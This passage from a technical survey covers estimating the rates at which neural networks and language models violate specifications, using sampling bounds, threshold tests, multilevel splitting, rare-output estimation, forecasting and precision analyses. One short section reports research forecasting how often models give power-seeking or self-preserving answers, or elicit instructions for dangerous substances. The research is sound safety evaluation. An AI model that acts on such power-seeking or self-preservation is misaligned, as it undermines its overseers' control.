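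*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) gives up soundness to describe preimages with fewer boxes. Its method, RF-ProVe, runs 20,000 random inputs through the network and trains a collection of shallow decision trees on the results. Each leaf that contains only inputs with the target output is a candidate box. RF-ProVe then tests n new inputs from the box and rejects it if any of them has a different output.

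If less than a share R of the box had the target output, the chance of n successes in a row would be less than Rⁿ. To keep this chance below δ, n must be at least ln δ ÷ ln R. With R = 99.5% and δ = 0.1%, 1,379 successful tests are enough.

The following results are averages, and the coverage figures, even PREMAP's, are estimates from 10,000 random inputs. The target coverage was 90% for VCAS and for Dubinsrejoin, a task in which an aircraft has to rejoin a formation, and 75% for the other two tasks.

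| Task | PREMAP: pieces, coverage, time | RF-ProVe: pieces, coverage, time |
|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 15, 90.8%, 12.8 s | 15, 90.5%, 0.3 s |
| Cartpole | 66, 75.5%, 32 s | 22, 76.8%, 4.5 s |
| Lunar Lander | 97, 75.1%, 85 s | 42, 75.6%, 59 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | 1,002, 78.7%, 656 s | 136, 90.1%, 66 s |

At most 0.3% of the volume in RF-ProVe's boxes had the wrong output, compared with none in PREMAP's. Without the test of new inputs, RF-ProVe's error rose to about 3.5% on Lunar Lander and Dubinsrejoin.

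RF-ProVe's guarantee applies to each box separately. If there were 32,000 candidates, the most that Marzari and colleagues consider, and all of them were bad, up to 32 could pass by chance. This is easy to fix, because raising n to about 3,450 would reduce the chance that any bad box passes to 0.1%. The method also accepts a box without new tests if it already contains enough training inputs with the target output. This is harder to justify, because the tree formed the box around those same inputs, so they are not an independent test of it.

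### Inputs, neurons and the cost of splitting

The number of inputs tends to limit splitting because undecided boxes collect along the border, which has only one dimension fewer than the region. With two inputs, the border is a line, and boxes with sides of 1/100 leave roughly 100 undecided. With five inputs, boxes of the same width leave roughly 100⁴, or 100 million, undecided, and with nine inputs roughly 10¹⁶. In each case the undecided boxes cover about 1% of the region, so the extra work does not narrow the interval. Adding neurons slows each check but does not by itself multiply the number of boxes in this way.

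The clearest evidence comes from #DNN-Verification, which kept the hidden layers the same and varied only the number of inputs. The exact algorithm took about three to four hours with two inputs and did not finish in 24 hours with five. CountingProVe's time rose much more slowly, from about 40 minutes with two inputs to 300 minutes with ten, because it follows a few hundred random paths instead of covering the whole border. With five inputs, it took about twice as long on ACAS Xu, which has 300 hidden neurons, as on the networks with 64, and it also used twice as many samples per split on ACAS Xu.

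Li and colleagues' results suggest the same thing, but less conclusively. Their networks for landing a rocket have nine inputs and only 100 hidden neurons, a third as many as the ACAS Xu networks. The intervals for the rocket networks were 8 to 65 percentage points wide, compared with 1.5 to 7.6 for ACAS Xu. But the program stopped much earlier on the rocket networks, when no undecided box had a probability above 0.1%, and took only 13 to 34 seconds. Some of the extra width therefore comes from the stopping rule. Li and colleagues did not run basic branch and bound on these networks because they expected the number of boxes to explode.

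Other results show that the difficulty depends on more than the number of inputs. The standard version of Cartpole has four inputs and Lunar Lander has eight, but PREMAP needed only about 50% more polytopes and less than three times as long for Lunar Lander. The border may depend on only some of the inputs, and diagonal cuts may follow it more closely. The regression-tree method's times also differed by a factor of eight among the nine ACAS Xu networks, which all have the same size and number of inputs.

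For some methods, the main problem is the number of neurons. The exact preimage method may need a separate piece for each pattern of active neurons, and the computation needed for interval belief structures grows exponentially with the number of neurons per layer. Network size can also affect splitting indirectly, because errors in the bounds build up over the layers and loose bounds leave more boxes undecided. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval arithmetic for part of the calculation, the output bounds changed by up to 5.6 in networks described as 256×4 and by up to 792 in one described as 256×6.

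Very wide networks can also exceed the memory of a GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the example of a layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons, whose weights alone take about 4 GB. Dividing the weights of wide networks between two GPUs reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% without changing the bounds. This lets a verifier check larger networks but does not reduce the number of boxes.

The dimension argument is therefore a good guide to how much computation is needed by methods that divide the input region into boxes, if the analyst counts only the inputs that vary within the region and affect the border. It does not predict how much computation is needed by methods that enumerate patterns of neurons.

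### Using the list of violating regions

Most of these methods produce a list of regions along with the percentage. Developers can use the list to see what the violations have in common, such as a particular combination of speed and distance. They can also draw new training examples from the violating regions, but these examples still need correct outputs, which a rule that only forbids one action does not provide. Retraining may move the borders of these regions, so the old list and percentage no longer apply afterward.

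A list can also block unsafe actions while the system is running. Before the system acts on the network's output, a monitor checks whether the current input lies in a listed box and, if it does, switches to a simpler backup controller. With eight inputs and 136 boxes, this takes at most 2,176 comparisons, which is fast enough for most control systems.

For blocking, the list should include every violation. A list that covers 90% of the violating volume would let the other 10% through, however accurate its boxes are. A safer monitor accepts the network's output only in regions where the verifier has proved that the specification holds, and blocks it in both violating and undecided regions. This monitor also intervenes unnecessarily. For ACAS Xu network 2-2, Li and colleagues proved that about 0.8% of the input probability was violating and left 6.8% undecided. The safer monitor would use the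 backup controller for all 7.6%, even though much of the undecided part may be harmless. Narrowing the interval would therefore also reduce unnecessary interventions.

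## Estimating the rate for models too large to encode

Counting and bounding both use a model's weights and become impractical for large networks. An image classifier can have tens of millions of neurons, and a language model's provider may only let outsiders send prompts and read the replies. Sampling only requires running the model. The analyst draws random inputs from the region according to the input weighting, runs the model on each one and checks the output against the specification. The share of outputs that violate the specification estimates the violation rate.

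### How many samples are enough

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an estimate is likely to be from the truth. If p is the true violation rate, p̂ the estimate and N the number of independent samples, then

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2Nt²)

To keep this probability at or below δ, the analyst needs

N ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2t²)

For an error of one percentage point (t = 0.01) at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this gives 18,445 samples. The formula doesn't include the size of the model or the region, so the number is the same for a decision tree and a network with billions of weights, although each run is slower on a larger model. Raising the confidence to 99.9% only about doubles the number of samples, to 38,005. Making the error ten times smaller at 95% confidence takes a hundred times as many samples, or about 1.8 million.

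When no sample violates the specification, a simpler calculation gives a much tighter limit. If the true violation rate is p, the chance that N independent samples all pass is (1 − p)ᴺ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/N, a result known as the rule of three. With no failures in 10,000 samples, the violation rate is below about 0.03% at 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality would only put it below 1.2%, because it doesn't account for how little results vary when the true rate is close to zero. For 99% confidence the limit is 4.6/N, and if one sample fails, the 95% limit is about 4.7/N.

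These limits hold only if the samples are independent and the model has not been fitted to them. A team that tests 10,000 inputs, repairs the failures and reruns the same 10,000 needs new samples before it can claim a rate below 0.03%. Stopping as soon as the results look good also invalidates the calculation, unless the analyst corrects for having checked them repeatedly.

The analyst also needs a way to sample from the set of inputs over which the rate is defined. If a rule's precondition holds for 1% of the region, sampling the whole region and discarding inputs that fail the precondition takes about 100 draws for each usable input. When positives are as rare as non-strict orders on seven nodes, random grids contain too few of them to estimate recall. A solver can produce positives directly, but the first few thousand it finds are not a random sample of all positives.

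### Absolute and relative error

The NPAQ paper shows that sampling cannot efficiently estimate a count to within a fixed factor. This seems to contradict the 18,445 samples above, but the two statements concern different kinds of error. Hoeffding's inequality limits the absolute error, in percentage points. A model counter's tolerance limits the relative error, as a multiple of the true count. To estimate a rate p to within 10% of its own value at 95% confidence, a sampler needs roughly 384 × (1 − p) ÷ p samples:

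| True violation rate | Samples for an error of one percentage point | Samples for an error of 10% of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18,445 | 384 |
| 10% | 18,445 | 3,500 |
| 1% | 18,445 | 38,000 |
| 0.01% | 18,445 | 3.8 million |
| one in a million | 18,445 | 384 million |
| one in a billion | 18,445 | 384 billion |

Suppose a model with 49 binary inputs violates its specification on exactly one of them. A random sample of 18,445 inputs will almost certainly contain no violation, and the resulting estimate of 0% will be off by only a tiny fraction of a percentage point. But the estimated count of zero is not within any factor of the true count, which is one. Random sampling would need about 1.7 quadrillion draws for a 95% chance of finding the violating input, while a SAT solver might deduce it from the formula.

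The relative error matters more when a system handles more inputs. A system that handles a billion inputs a day would fail about 1,000 times a day at a failure rate of one in a million, and about once a day at one in a billion. A test with 18,445 samples would usually give an estimate of 0% for both rates.

### Testing against a threshold

Analysts often only need to know whether the violation rate is below some limit. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, a tool for checking this. The user sets a threshold θ, a margin η and a confidence parameter δ. PROVERO should return "yes" if the true rate is at most θ and "no" if it is above θ + η, each with probability at least 1 − δ. Either answer is acceptable for rates in between.

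The basic test distinguishes "at most θ₁" from "more than θ₂", using

N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² ÷ (θ₂ − θ₁)² × ln(1/δ)

samples. At 99% confidence, it takes about 870 samples to tell a rate of at most 15% from one above 25%, but about 4.6 million to tell 10% from 10.1%. PROVERO therefore starts with wide gaps on both sides of the threshold. If the rate is clearly above 25%, it is also above 10.1%, and PROVERO can stop. If the result is unclear, it halves the gaps and tries again. Each test is another chance of error, so PROVERO divides δ by the largest number of tests that it might run.

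Baluta and colleagues report that PROVERO needs 4,246 samples when the threshold is 10%, the margin is 0.1 points and the true rate is 30%, compared with more than 55 million for estimating the rate directly. Their formula for direct estimation is loose. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 9.2 million samples would be enough for the same decision, which is still more than 2,000 times as many as PROVERO needs.

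The experiments measured adversarial density, the violation rate for local robustness, on 33 networks for MNIST digits and five for ImageNet photographs. The MNIST networks had up to about 90,000 hidden units, and the ImageNet networks had 15 to 50 million hidden units. PROVERO gave a definite answer for more than 95% of the MNIST cases within 10 minutes each, and for more than 98% of the ImageNet cases within about 33 minutes each. NPAQ could not handle any of these networks. The yes-or-no verifier ERAN ran out of time on all the ImageNet networks. On MNIST, it was inconclusive for more than half of the inputs once pixels could change by more than 5% of the brightness range. However, ERAN is designed to prove that no violation exists, while a "yes" from PROVERO allows a small share of violations.

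At a threshold of 0.01% and a margin of 0.1 points, PROVERO used 80,424 samples per image on the MNIST networks, 687 times fewer than the paper's figure for direct estimation. But by the formula above, a single test of 0.01% against 0.11% would take only about 19,000 samples. The saving here came from asking a yes-or-no question about a small rate, and testing in stages required more samples than a single test would have. Stages help when the margin is much smaller than the threshold and the true rate is far from the threshold, as in the 10% example.

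Baluta and colleagues also used PROVERO to find the largest change in the pixels at which the density of violations stays below about 0.1%. Across the networks, the size of this change correlated strongly with the smallest change that two standard attacks needed to fool the network (the average correlation was 0.86 for one attack and 0.84 for the other). The correlation was as low as 0.39 for one network, so the measure can't replace an attack where an adversary will search for the nearest violation.

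### Multilevel splitting for rare violations

PROVERO needs billions of samples to test a threshold of one in a billion. Multilevel splitting, which dates from a 1951 paper on particle transmission, estimates rates this low with fewer samples by dividing one rare event into several common ones. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapted the method to neural networks.

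The method needs a score that shows how close an input is to violating the specification and is zero or more when it does. For a classifier, this can be the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the right one. With the main settings in the paper, a run works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 random inputs and calculate their scores.
2. Set a level that the top 10% of the inputs reach, and record the share 0.1.
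3. Discard the other inputs and copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy through the region in 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 with a higher level. When the level reaches zero, record the share of inputs that violate the specification and multiply all the recorded shares.

Splitting expresses a violation rate of one in a million as a product of six shares of 0.1. If the inputs at every level were independent, the standard error of the estimate would be about 7%. Splitting needs about 60 million evaluations of the network, nearly all of them for the random steps, while plain sampling would need about 185 million for the same error. At a rate of one in a billion, splitting needs about 90 million evaluations and plain sampling about 120 billion. The number of evaluations splitting needs grows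 with the number of zeros in the rate, so its advantage over plain sampling is small at moderate rates and becomes very large as violations get rarer.

Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Formal verifiers had already checked 500 properties of this network and shown that it could violate 172 of them. Splitting found violations for all 172 and returned a rate of zero for the other 328. Plain sampling with 10 billion inputs missed eight of the 172. A typical splitting run took three seconds, compared with about three minutes for plain sampling.

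They also applied it to larger networks, including an image classifier with about two million parameters. The estimates agreed with plain sampling wherever violations were common enough for it to measure. Images with more pixels needed more random steps for the same accuracy. In another test, training a digit classifier to resist small changes also made it more robust to changes twice as large. Its robustness to changes three times as large began to fall after about 20 rounds of training, which a yes-or-no verdict could not have shown.

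When no violation exists, the level would keep rising towards zero forever, so the program stops and returns an estimate of zero once its running estimate falls below a chosen minimum. In the training experiment this minimum was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. The program can also return zero when the true rate is higher than this. If the violations lie in a small pocket surrounded by inputs with low scores, the program can discard every input near the pocket at an early level and move towards a region that contains no violations. A positive estimate proves that violations exist, because the program has found some, but neither result comes with a confidence level like PROVERO's.

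### From images to prompts

For a language model, the input region is usually a probability distribution over prompts, and the specification is a condition on the generated text. Most language models choose each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to probabilities they calculate, so the same prompt can produce different responses. The satisfaction rate is then an average over both prompts and responses.

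Plain sampling works as before. If an analyst draws 10,000 prompts from a distribution, generates one response to each and finds no violations, the violation rate for that distribution is below about 0.03% at 95% confidence. Generating 100 responses to each of 100 prompts also takes 10,000 responses, but it usually gives less information about the distribution because it covers only 100 prompts.

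The judge adds another source of error. A program can decide whether a response is valid code or gives the right sum, but judging whether a response is harmful usually takes a person or another language model. If the judge catches only 80% of violations, the limit of 0.03% rises to nearly 0.04%. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of good responses, a model that never violates the specification would still appear to violate it about ten times in 10,000 responses.

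A statistical certificate for knowledge or bias can use the same calculation. To certify knowledge, an analyst could generate questions at random from a database of facts and check the model's answers against it. If the model answers 240 of 250 questions correctly, the exact binomial interval puts the true rate between about 93% and 98% at 95% confidence. To certify the absence of a bias, the analyst could randomly draw pairs of prompts that differ only in the gender of the person described, and have a judge decide whether the responses treat the two people differently. Either certificate covers only the distribution that produced the prompts, and real users may phrase their questions differently or ask about other facts.

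### Rare single-token outputs

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied outputs too rare to measure by plain sampling. They used small models with one, two or four layers that always choose the most probable token, and estimated how often a particular token would follow a random prompt. Because the event is a specific token, no judge is needed to tell whether it occurred. They took the prompts from eight artificial distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or Spanish words, and drew every token independently.

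To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) prompts per distribution. They then selected 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws prompts from a distribution that makes the target more common and then weights each prompt to correct for the change. Suppose the target appears only when two positions both contain a certain token, which has a probability of 1/1,000 in each, so the true rate is one in a million. If the sampler raises both probabilities to 1/2, a quarter of its prompts trigger the target. Each of those prompts receives the weight (0.001 ÷ 0.5)², or 0.000004, and the rest count as zero, so the average over all prompts is one in a million.

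For real models, the sampler has to find which tokens to favour. One method adjusts each position separately, using gradients to estimate how much each token raises the target's score. The other takes a random walk through whole prompts, changing one token at a time, so it can also find tokens that work only in combination. The separate adjustments did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones.

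Wu and Hilton also tried methods that don't search for a triggering prompt. The better of these splits each of the model's final internal vectors into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 vectors into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but the result is reliable only if the two parts are independent, a stronger condition than uncorrelated. This method was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than fitting a normal distribution to the scores.

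Such methods could still be necessary. If a model scrambled its input with a cryptographic hash function, nobody could find a prompt that leads to a chosen output, but treating the function's output as random would give a good estimate of the chosen output's probability.

The ranking of the methods depends on how the evaluation treats errors. Many importance-sampling estimates were exactly zero, which the chosen error measure can't handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that an analyst who needs an estimate doesn't have those probabilities. They introduce a measure that remains finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

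They also apply multilevel splitting to language models. Text is difficult to change in small random steps because replacing one word can make a large difference, so their method changes the model's internal vectors instead. It first fits a probability distribution to the vectors that ordinary prompts produce. The score is the target token's lead over the strongest other token, and it reaches zero when the target would come next.

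When over- and underestimates counted about equally, splitting beat all the earlier methods on the same small models with one and four layers, and tied with the vector-combining method on those with two. When underestimates counted much more, the vector-combining method did best because it tends to overestimate. A developer who wants to avoid missing a serious risk might therefore prefer the vector-combining method, even though it is less accurate.

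For the rarest targets, even the reference values are uncertain. An event with a probability of one in a billion should occur about four times in 2³² prompts, which gives a relative standard error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu warn that their estimates are not certified bounds, since the fitted distribution may be wrong and some vectors the method finds may not correspond to any possible prompt. Nobody has shown that the results hold for large models.

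Other work from 2026 considers longer outputs. According to Parulekar and Liu, Angell and colleagues estimate how often one fixed prompt leads to a harmful response by drawing responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighting them, while Dorman and colleagues use a random walk over complete responses.

### Forecasting rare behaviour at a larger scale

A developer might test 1,000 prompts but expect users to send millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the small test to the larger deployment. They measure each test prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability provides information even when no test response shows the behaviour.

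The extrapolation relies on how the highest of these probabilities grow with the number of prompts. If Q(n) is the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, the method assumes that −log Q(n) follows a power law in n. For example, suppose Q is 10⁻⁸ for the top prompt in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the top prompt in 1,000. −log Q has halved with a tenfold increase in n, and under a power law it halves again with each further tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the top prompt in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the top in 100,000. Jones and colleagues fit the law to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect this pattern but doesn't guarantee it.

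In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of the requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. On average they were wrong by a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the probabilities. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

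Most of these tests counted only one specific harmful sentence as the unwanted behaviour, because a model's probability of producing a given sentence can be calculated in a single run. This misses responses that give the same information in other words. In a smaller test, the researchers generated complete responses and checked them for a keyword. The forecasts correctly predicted whether any prompt would produce the keyword more than half the time in 75% of cases. Checking for a keyword is still crude, since a response can contain it without giving usable instructions.

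The same method forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts, the instructions that developers give a model before a conversation. Its forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points. Judging only requires checking which answer the model chose, but Jones and colleagues point out that a model may behave differently when it isn't choosing from a list.

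A harmful response can be likely overall even when the highest probability for any single prompt is low. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk, and with 1,000 test prompts their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

These forecasts have no confidence intervals, and the experiments checked them only for deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the test. They also assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which is false when attackers learn from failed attempts.

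### Certain bounds for one prompt

*BEAVER* (December 2025) gives guaranteed bounds on the satisfaction rate, but for one prompt at a time. The method builds a tree of possible responses in which each branch adds a token and carries the model's probability for that token. Every path in the tree ends in a complete response that passes a check, a complete response that fails it, or an unfinished response. The total probability of the passing responses is a lower bound on the satisfaction rate. Adding the probability of the unfinished ones gives an upper bound.

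Suppose a prompt asks for a number, and the response must contain nothing else. The model starts with "12" with probability 60%, "about" with probability 30%, and something else with probability 10%. After "12", it stops with probability 90%. After "about", it writes "12" with probability 80%, and then stops with probability 90%.

| Responses explored | Passing | Failing | Unfinished | Satisfaction rate |
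|---|---|---|---|---|
| only the first token | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% to 100% |
| also "12" | 54% | 0% | 46% | 54% to 100% |
| also "about 12" | 54% | 21.6% | 24.4% | 54% to 78.4% |

Like the box-splitting methods for continuous inputs, the search can stop at any time and still give correct bounds. It needs access to the token probabilities and a program that can check every complete response. The check can be as complicated as the analyst likes, but it can't settle unfinished responses early, which makes long responses difficult. If a response has 200 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 95%, the whole response has a probability of 0.0035%, so the search would have to complete a very large number of responses to narrow the bounds.

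An analyst can extend the result to a distribution of prompts by sampling prompts and averaging their bounds, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of any quantity between 0 and 1. With 18,445 random prompts, the rate for the distribution lies between the average lower bound minus one percentage point and the average upper bound plus one percentage point, with 95% confidence.

### Choosing between counting, bounding and sampling

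Testing about 18,445 random samples is a reasonable start for any model that runs quickly. If 7% of them violate the specification, the true rate is between 6% and 8% at 95% confidence, and many analysts will need nothing more. If none do, the rate is below about 0.016%, and the next step depends on whether smaller rates matter. Sampling cannot prove that a large region contains no violations, so an analyst who needs that proof should use a yes-or-no verifier.

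Counting is worthwhile less often than the theory suggests. Plain sampling roughly matches the guarantee of ApproxMC's common settings (within a factor of 1.8 at 80% confidence) once the sample is large enough to expect six violations. If one input in a million violates the rule, that takes six million runs, which is manageable for the small networks that counters can handle. A counter is the better choice when violations are much rarer than one in a million, when the count must be exact, or when random inputs almost never meet the rule's precondition.

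| Situation | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| one decision tree and a box-shaped region | add up the leaves | exact rate |
| discrete inputs, a small model and very rare violations | model counting | exact count, or a count within a chosen factor at a stated confidence |
| continuous inputs, only a few of which vary | splitting the region with sound bounds | interval that is certain to contain the rate, and a list of regions |
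| any model, where an error of about a point is acceptable | plain sampling | rate with a stated error and confidence |
| any model and a fixed limit on the rate | threshold test | yes or no at a stated confidence |
| very rare violations and a useful score | multilevel splitting | estimate with no stated confidence, and examples of violations |
| one prompt with short answers | search over partial outputs | interval that is certain to contain the rate for that prompt |
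| many more prompts in use than in testing | forecast from the highest elicitation probabilities | extrapolation with no stated confidence |

An analyst can also combine bounding and sampling. For ACAS Xu network 2-2, where the regression-tree method left 6.8% of the input probability undecided, the analyst can sample only the undecided regions. To estimate the overall rate to within one percentage point, the analyst then needs to estimate the rate in those regions to within about 15 points, which takes 86 samples at 95% confidence. With 18,445 samples, the overall error falls below 0.07 points.

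## Reading counts against a known ground truth

Usman and colleagues tested MCML and QuantifyML on models that had to recognise properties of relations, such as whether a grid describes a partial order. Each property has a ground-truth predicate, so readers can work out from the published scores how many mistakes each model makes, and why a model that does well on a test set can do badly over the whole input region.

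### The MCML experiment

For each of 16 properties, Usman and colleagues used Alloy to list every positive example, with symmetry breaking on. They then drew the same number of negative examples at random, so that a model could not score well by always predicting "no". They trained six kinds of model, including decision trees, support vector machines and small neural networks, on between 1% and 75% of the data and tested them on the rest.

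The test scores were high even with little training data. One decision tree learned partial orders on six nodes (here, relations that are antisymmetric and transitive) from 1% of the data, or about 1,650 grids. It labelled 98% of the remaining grids correctly.

MCML then counted the decision trees' mistakes over the whole region. The tree for partial orders had a precision of 0.9936 on the test set but 0.0059 over the region, so only about one in 170 of the grids it accepted there was a partial order. Its recall stayed at 0.999, and its accuracy fell only from 0.9963 to 0.9675. The counter finished for 15 of the 16 properties, and precision was close to zero for 12 of them. The trees for reflexive and irreflexive relations were perfect, because they only had to check whether each node relates to itself.

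Usman and colleagues attribute the low precision to a high false positive rate. They conclude that the trees had probably learned patterns in the training data that do not generalise, and that the test scores give a false sense of confidence.

### How the base rate affects precision

Precision depends on the model and also on the base rate, which is the share of positives among the inputs. If π is the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate (the share of negatives that the model accepts), then

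precision = rπ ÷ (rπ + f(1 − π))

Half the examples in the balanced test sets were positive. Over the whole region, positives are usually very rare, so a model with a low false positive rate can still accept far more negatives than positives.

In the QuantifyML experiment, Usman and colleagues trained decision trees and neural networks on graphs with four nodes. These graphs have 65,536 possible grids, of which only 219 are non-strict orders. The decision tree for this property had a precision of 1.0000 on the test set but 0.1069 over all the grids, with a recall of 1 in both cases. These figures imply that it accepts 2,048 grids, of which 1,829 are false positives.

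The tree wrongly accepts 2.8% of the 65,317 negatives in the whole region. On a balanced set of 219 positives and 219 random negatives, it would accept about six negatives and have a precision of about 97%. Precision fell by 89 percentage points between the test set and the whole region. Fewer than three of those points come from mistakes that the test set missed, and the rest come from the change in base rate from one in two to one in 299.

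The test set was also very small. The published scores are consistent with a test set of 44 graphs, a tenth of the balanced data, including about 21 negatives. A tree that accepts 2.8% of negatives has a 55% chance of rejecting all 21, so a perfect score was not surprising.

The tree for strict orders, which forbid self-links instead of requiring them, has the same scores over the whole region as the tree for non-strict orders. On its test set, it wrongly accepted two negatives and had a precision of 92%. The QuantifyML paper describes it as apparently the worst tree by test scores, but its test result differs by only those two graphs from that of the non-strict tree, which looked perfect.

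The base rate also makes it misleading to compare precision between properties. The following figures cover all 65,536 grids, and the false positive rates come from the published scores and the known number of positives:

| Property | Positives | Tree: precision | Tree: false positive rate | Network: precision | Network: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| non-strict order | 219 | 10.7% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 9.5% |
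| preorder (reflexive and transitive) | 355 | 15.0% | 3.1% | 4.3% | 11.8% |
| partial order | 3,504 | 86.9% | 0.9% | 20.0% | 16.4% |
| transitive | 3,994 | 75.2% | 2.1% | 18.6% | 20.6% |
| antisymmetric | 11,664 | 100% | 0% | 42.1% | 27.1% |

The network for antisymmetric relations has the highest precision of the five networks but also accepts the largest share of negatives. Its precision is higher only because 18% of all grids are antisymmetric.

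Comparing two models on the same property avoids this problem. The tree and the network for strict orders had identical test scores, but over the whole region the tree made 1,829 mistakes and the network about 3,870. Usman and colleagues rightly use this pair to show that test scores can hide a difference between models. A test on 1,000 random grids would usually have revealed the difference too.

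### Why the MCML trees also made more mistakes

In the MCML experiment, the false positive rate itself rose. It can be calculated for the test set, for the region with symmetry breaking, and for the full region without it:

| Property (nodes) | Test set | Region with symmetry breaking | Full region |
|---|---|---|---|
| antisymmetric (5) | 1.30% | 3.17% | 1.29% |
| partial order (6) | 0.64% | 3.25% | 0.62% |
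| transitive (6) | 0.91% | 1.34% | 0.85% |
| non-strict order (7) | 0.11% | 0.56% | 0.10% |
| injective (8) | 0.39% | 11.11% | 0.39% |

The test sets predicted the false positive rate in the full region almost perfectly, probably because Usman and colleagues drew the negatives at random from that region. However, all the positives in the training data met the symmetry-breaking conditions, and most random negatives did not. A tree could therefore separate the two groups partly by checking those conditions. This would no longer work in the reduced region, where every grid meets them. Usman and colleagues applied symmetry breaking to the region to make it resemble the training data, but this made it resemble only the positives.

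Even so, the base rate explains most of the fall in precision for partial orders. The published scores imply that the reduced region contains roughly 430 million grids, of which about one in 5,200 is a partial order. If the false positive rate had stayed at 0.64%, precision would still have fallen from 99.4% to about 3%. The false positive rate rose to 3.25%, which lowered precision further, to 0.59%.

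The class ratio (positives to negatives) can also matter in training, since a tree trained on more negatives has more examples from which to learn what to reject. When Usman and colleagues varied the ratio, precision ranged from 0.19 to 0.97, so a reader needs to know the ratio in both the training and the evaluation data to interpret a precision figure.

### The case for the whole-region figure

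The one-to-one ratio was chosen for training and is no more natural than the ratio in the whole region. Few applications would give a model equal numbers of orders and random grids. Counting over the whole region at least gives a figure that does not depend on which examples someone collected.

Precision over the region is the right measure for some uses. For example, Usman and colleagues suggest that a trained classifier could help generate test inputs for software. If a developer used a solver to pick random grids from all those in the region that the partial-order tree accepts, only about six in 1,000 would be valid, even though the tree scores high on a balanced test.

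They also suggest using a classifier as a run-time check that a program's data still have the right structure. The base rate is then the share of program states that are valid, which is probably close to one in a working program, so precision would be high. The share of faulty states that the check misses would matter more. But a software fault often changes only a few entries in a valid grid, and the false positive rate for random grids is a poor guide to how often the check would miss such faults.

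Random negatives are very easy to reject. A non-strict order on four nodes must include all four self-links, and only one grid in 16 does. A model that checked only these four entries would accept 4,096 grids, including all 219 orders. Its false positive rate would be 5.9%, and it would score about 97% on a balanced test set despite having learned only one of the three conditions that define a non-strict order.

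QuantifyML's network for non-strict orders did worse than this simple rule. It scored 97.7% on the test set, but the counts imply that it accepts about 6,400 of the 65,536 grids. The network had not fully learned even the easiest condition, that all four self-links be present. Only 4,096 grids meet that condition, so at least 2,300 of the accepted grids lack a self-link.

The tree did better, but it may also wrongly accept many near misses. If all of its 1,829 false positives are among the 3,877 grids that have all four self-links but are not orders, it accepts 47% of these harder negatives. So Usman and colleagues have good reason to doubt that the models had learned the properties, but the fall in precision is weak evidence that they hadn't. The false positive rate on near misses would test this more directly, and it would not depend on how many easy negatives the region contains.

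Recall is better evidence of poor generalisation because it does not depend on the base rate. When Usman and colleagues took trees trained with symmetry breaking and evaluated them over the full region, recall fell from 99.9% to 34.4% for partial orders, and from 99.8% to 6.7% for functions, in which each node has exactly one outgoing link. The trees missed most valid relations when the nodes were numbered differently. The original test sets could not show this because their positives came from the same reduced list as the training data.

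### When the specification is wrong

A low score can also come from a mistake in the ground-truth predicate. This seems to have happened with QuantifyML's results for connex relations, in which any two nodes have a link in at least one direction.

Four nodes form six pairs of different nodes. Each pair can have a link one way, the other way or both ways, which gives 3⁶ = 729 combinations. If "any two nodes" includes a node paired with itself, all four self-links must be present, so there are 729 connex relations. If it refers only to different nodes, each self-link can be present or absent, so there are 16 × 729 = 11,664.

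The training data appear to follow the narrower definition. On the test set, the tree's accuracy was 0.9932 (145/146), its precision 0.9865 (73/74) and its recall 1.0000 (73/73). These fractions fit a test set of 146 graphs, about a tenth of a balanced set with 729 positives. But the scores over the whole region (accuracy 0.8179, precision 0.4219 and recall 0.0625) fit 11,664 positives and imply that the tree accepts 1,728 grids, of which exactly 729 count as correct.

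A recall of 0.0625 is one sixteenth, the share of the 11,664 relations that have all four self-links. The simplest explanation is that the tree learned to accept all 729 relations that the training data called connex, and that the counter then compared it with the broader definition. The scores under the two definitions would be:

| | Broader definition (published) | Narrower definition (recalculated) |
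|---|---|---|
| Connex relations | 11,664 | 729 |
| True positives | 729 | 729 |
| False positives | 999 | 999 |
| False negatives | 10,935 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 81.8% | 98.5% |
| Precision | 42.2% | 42.2% |
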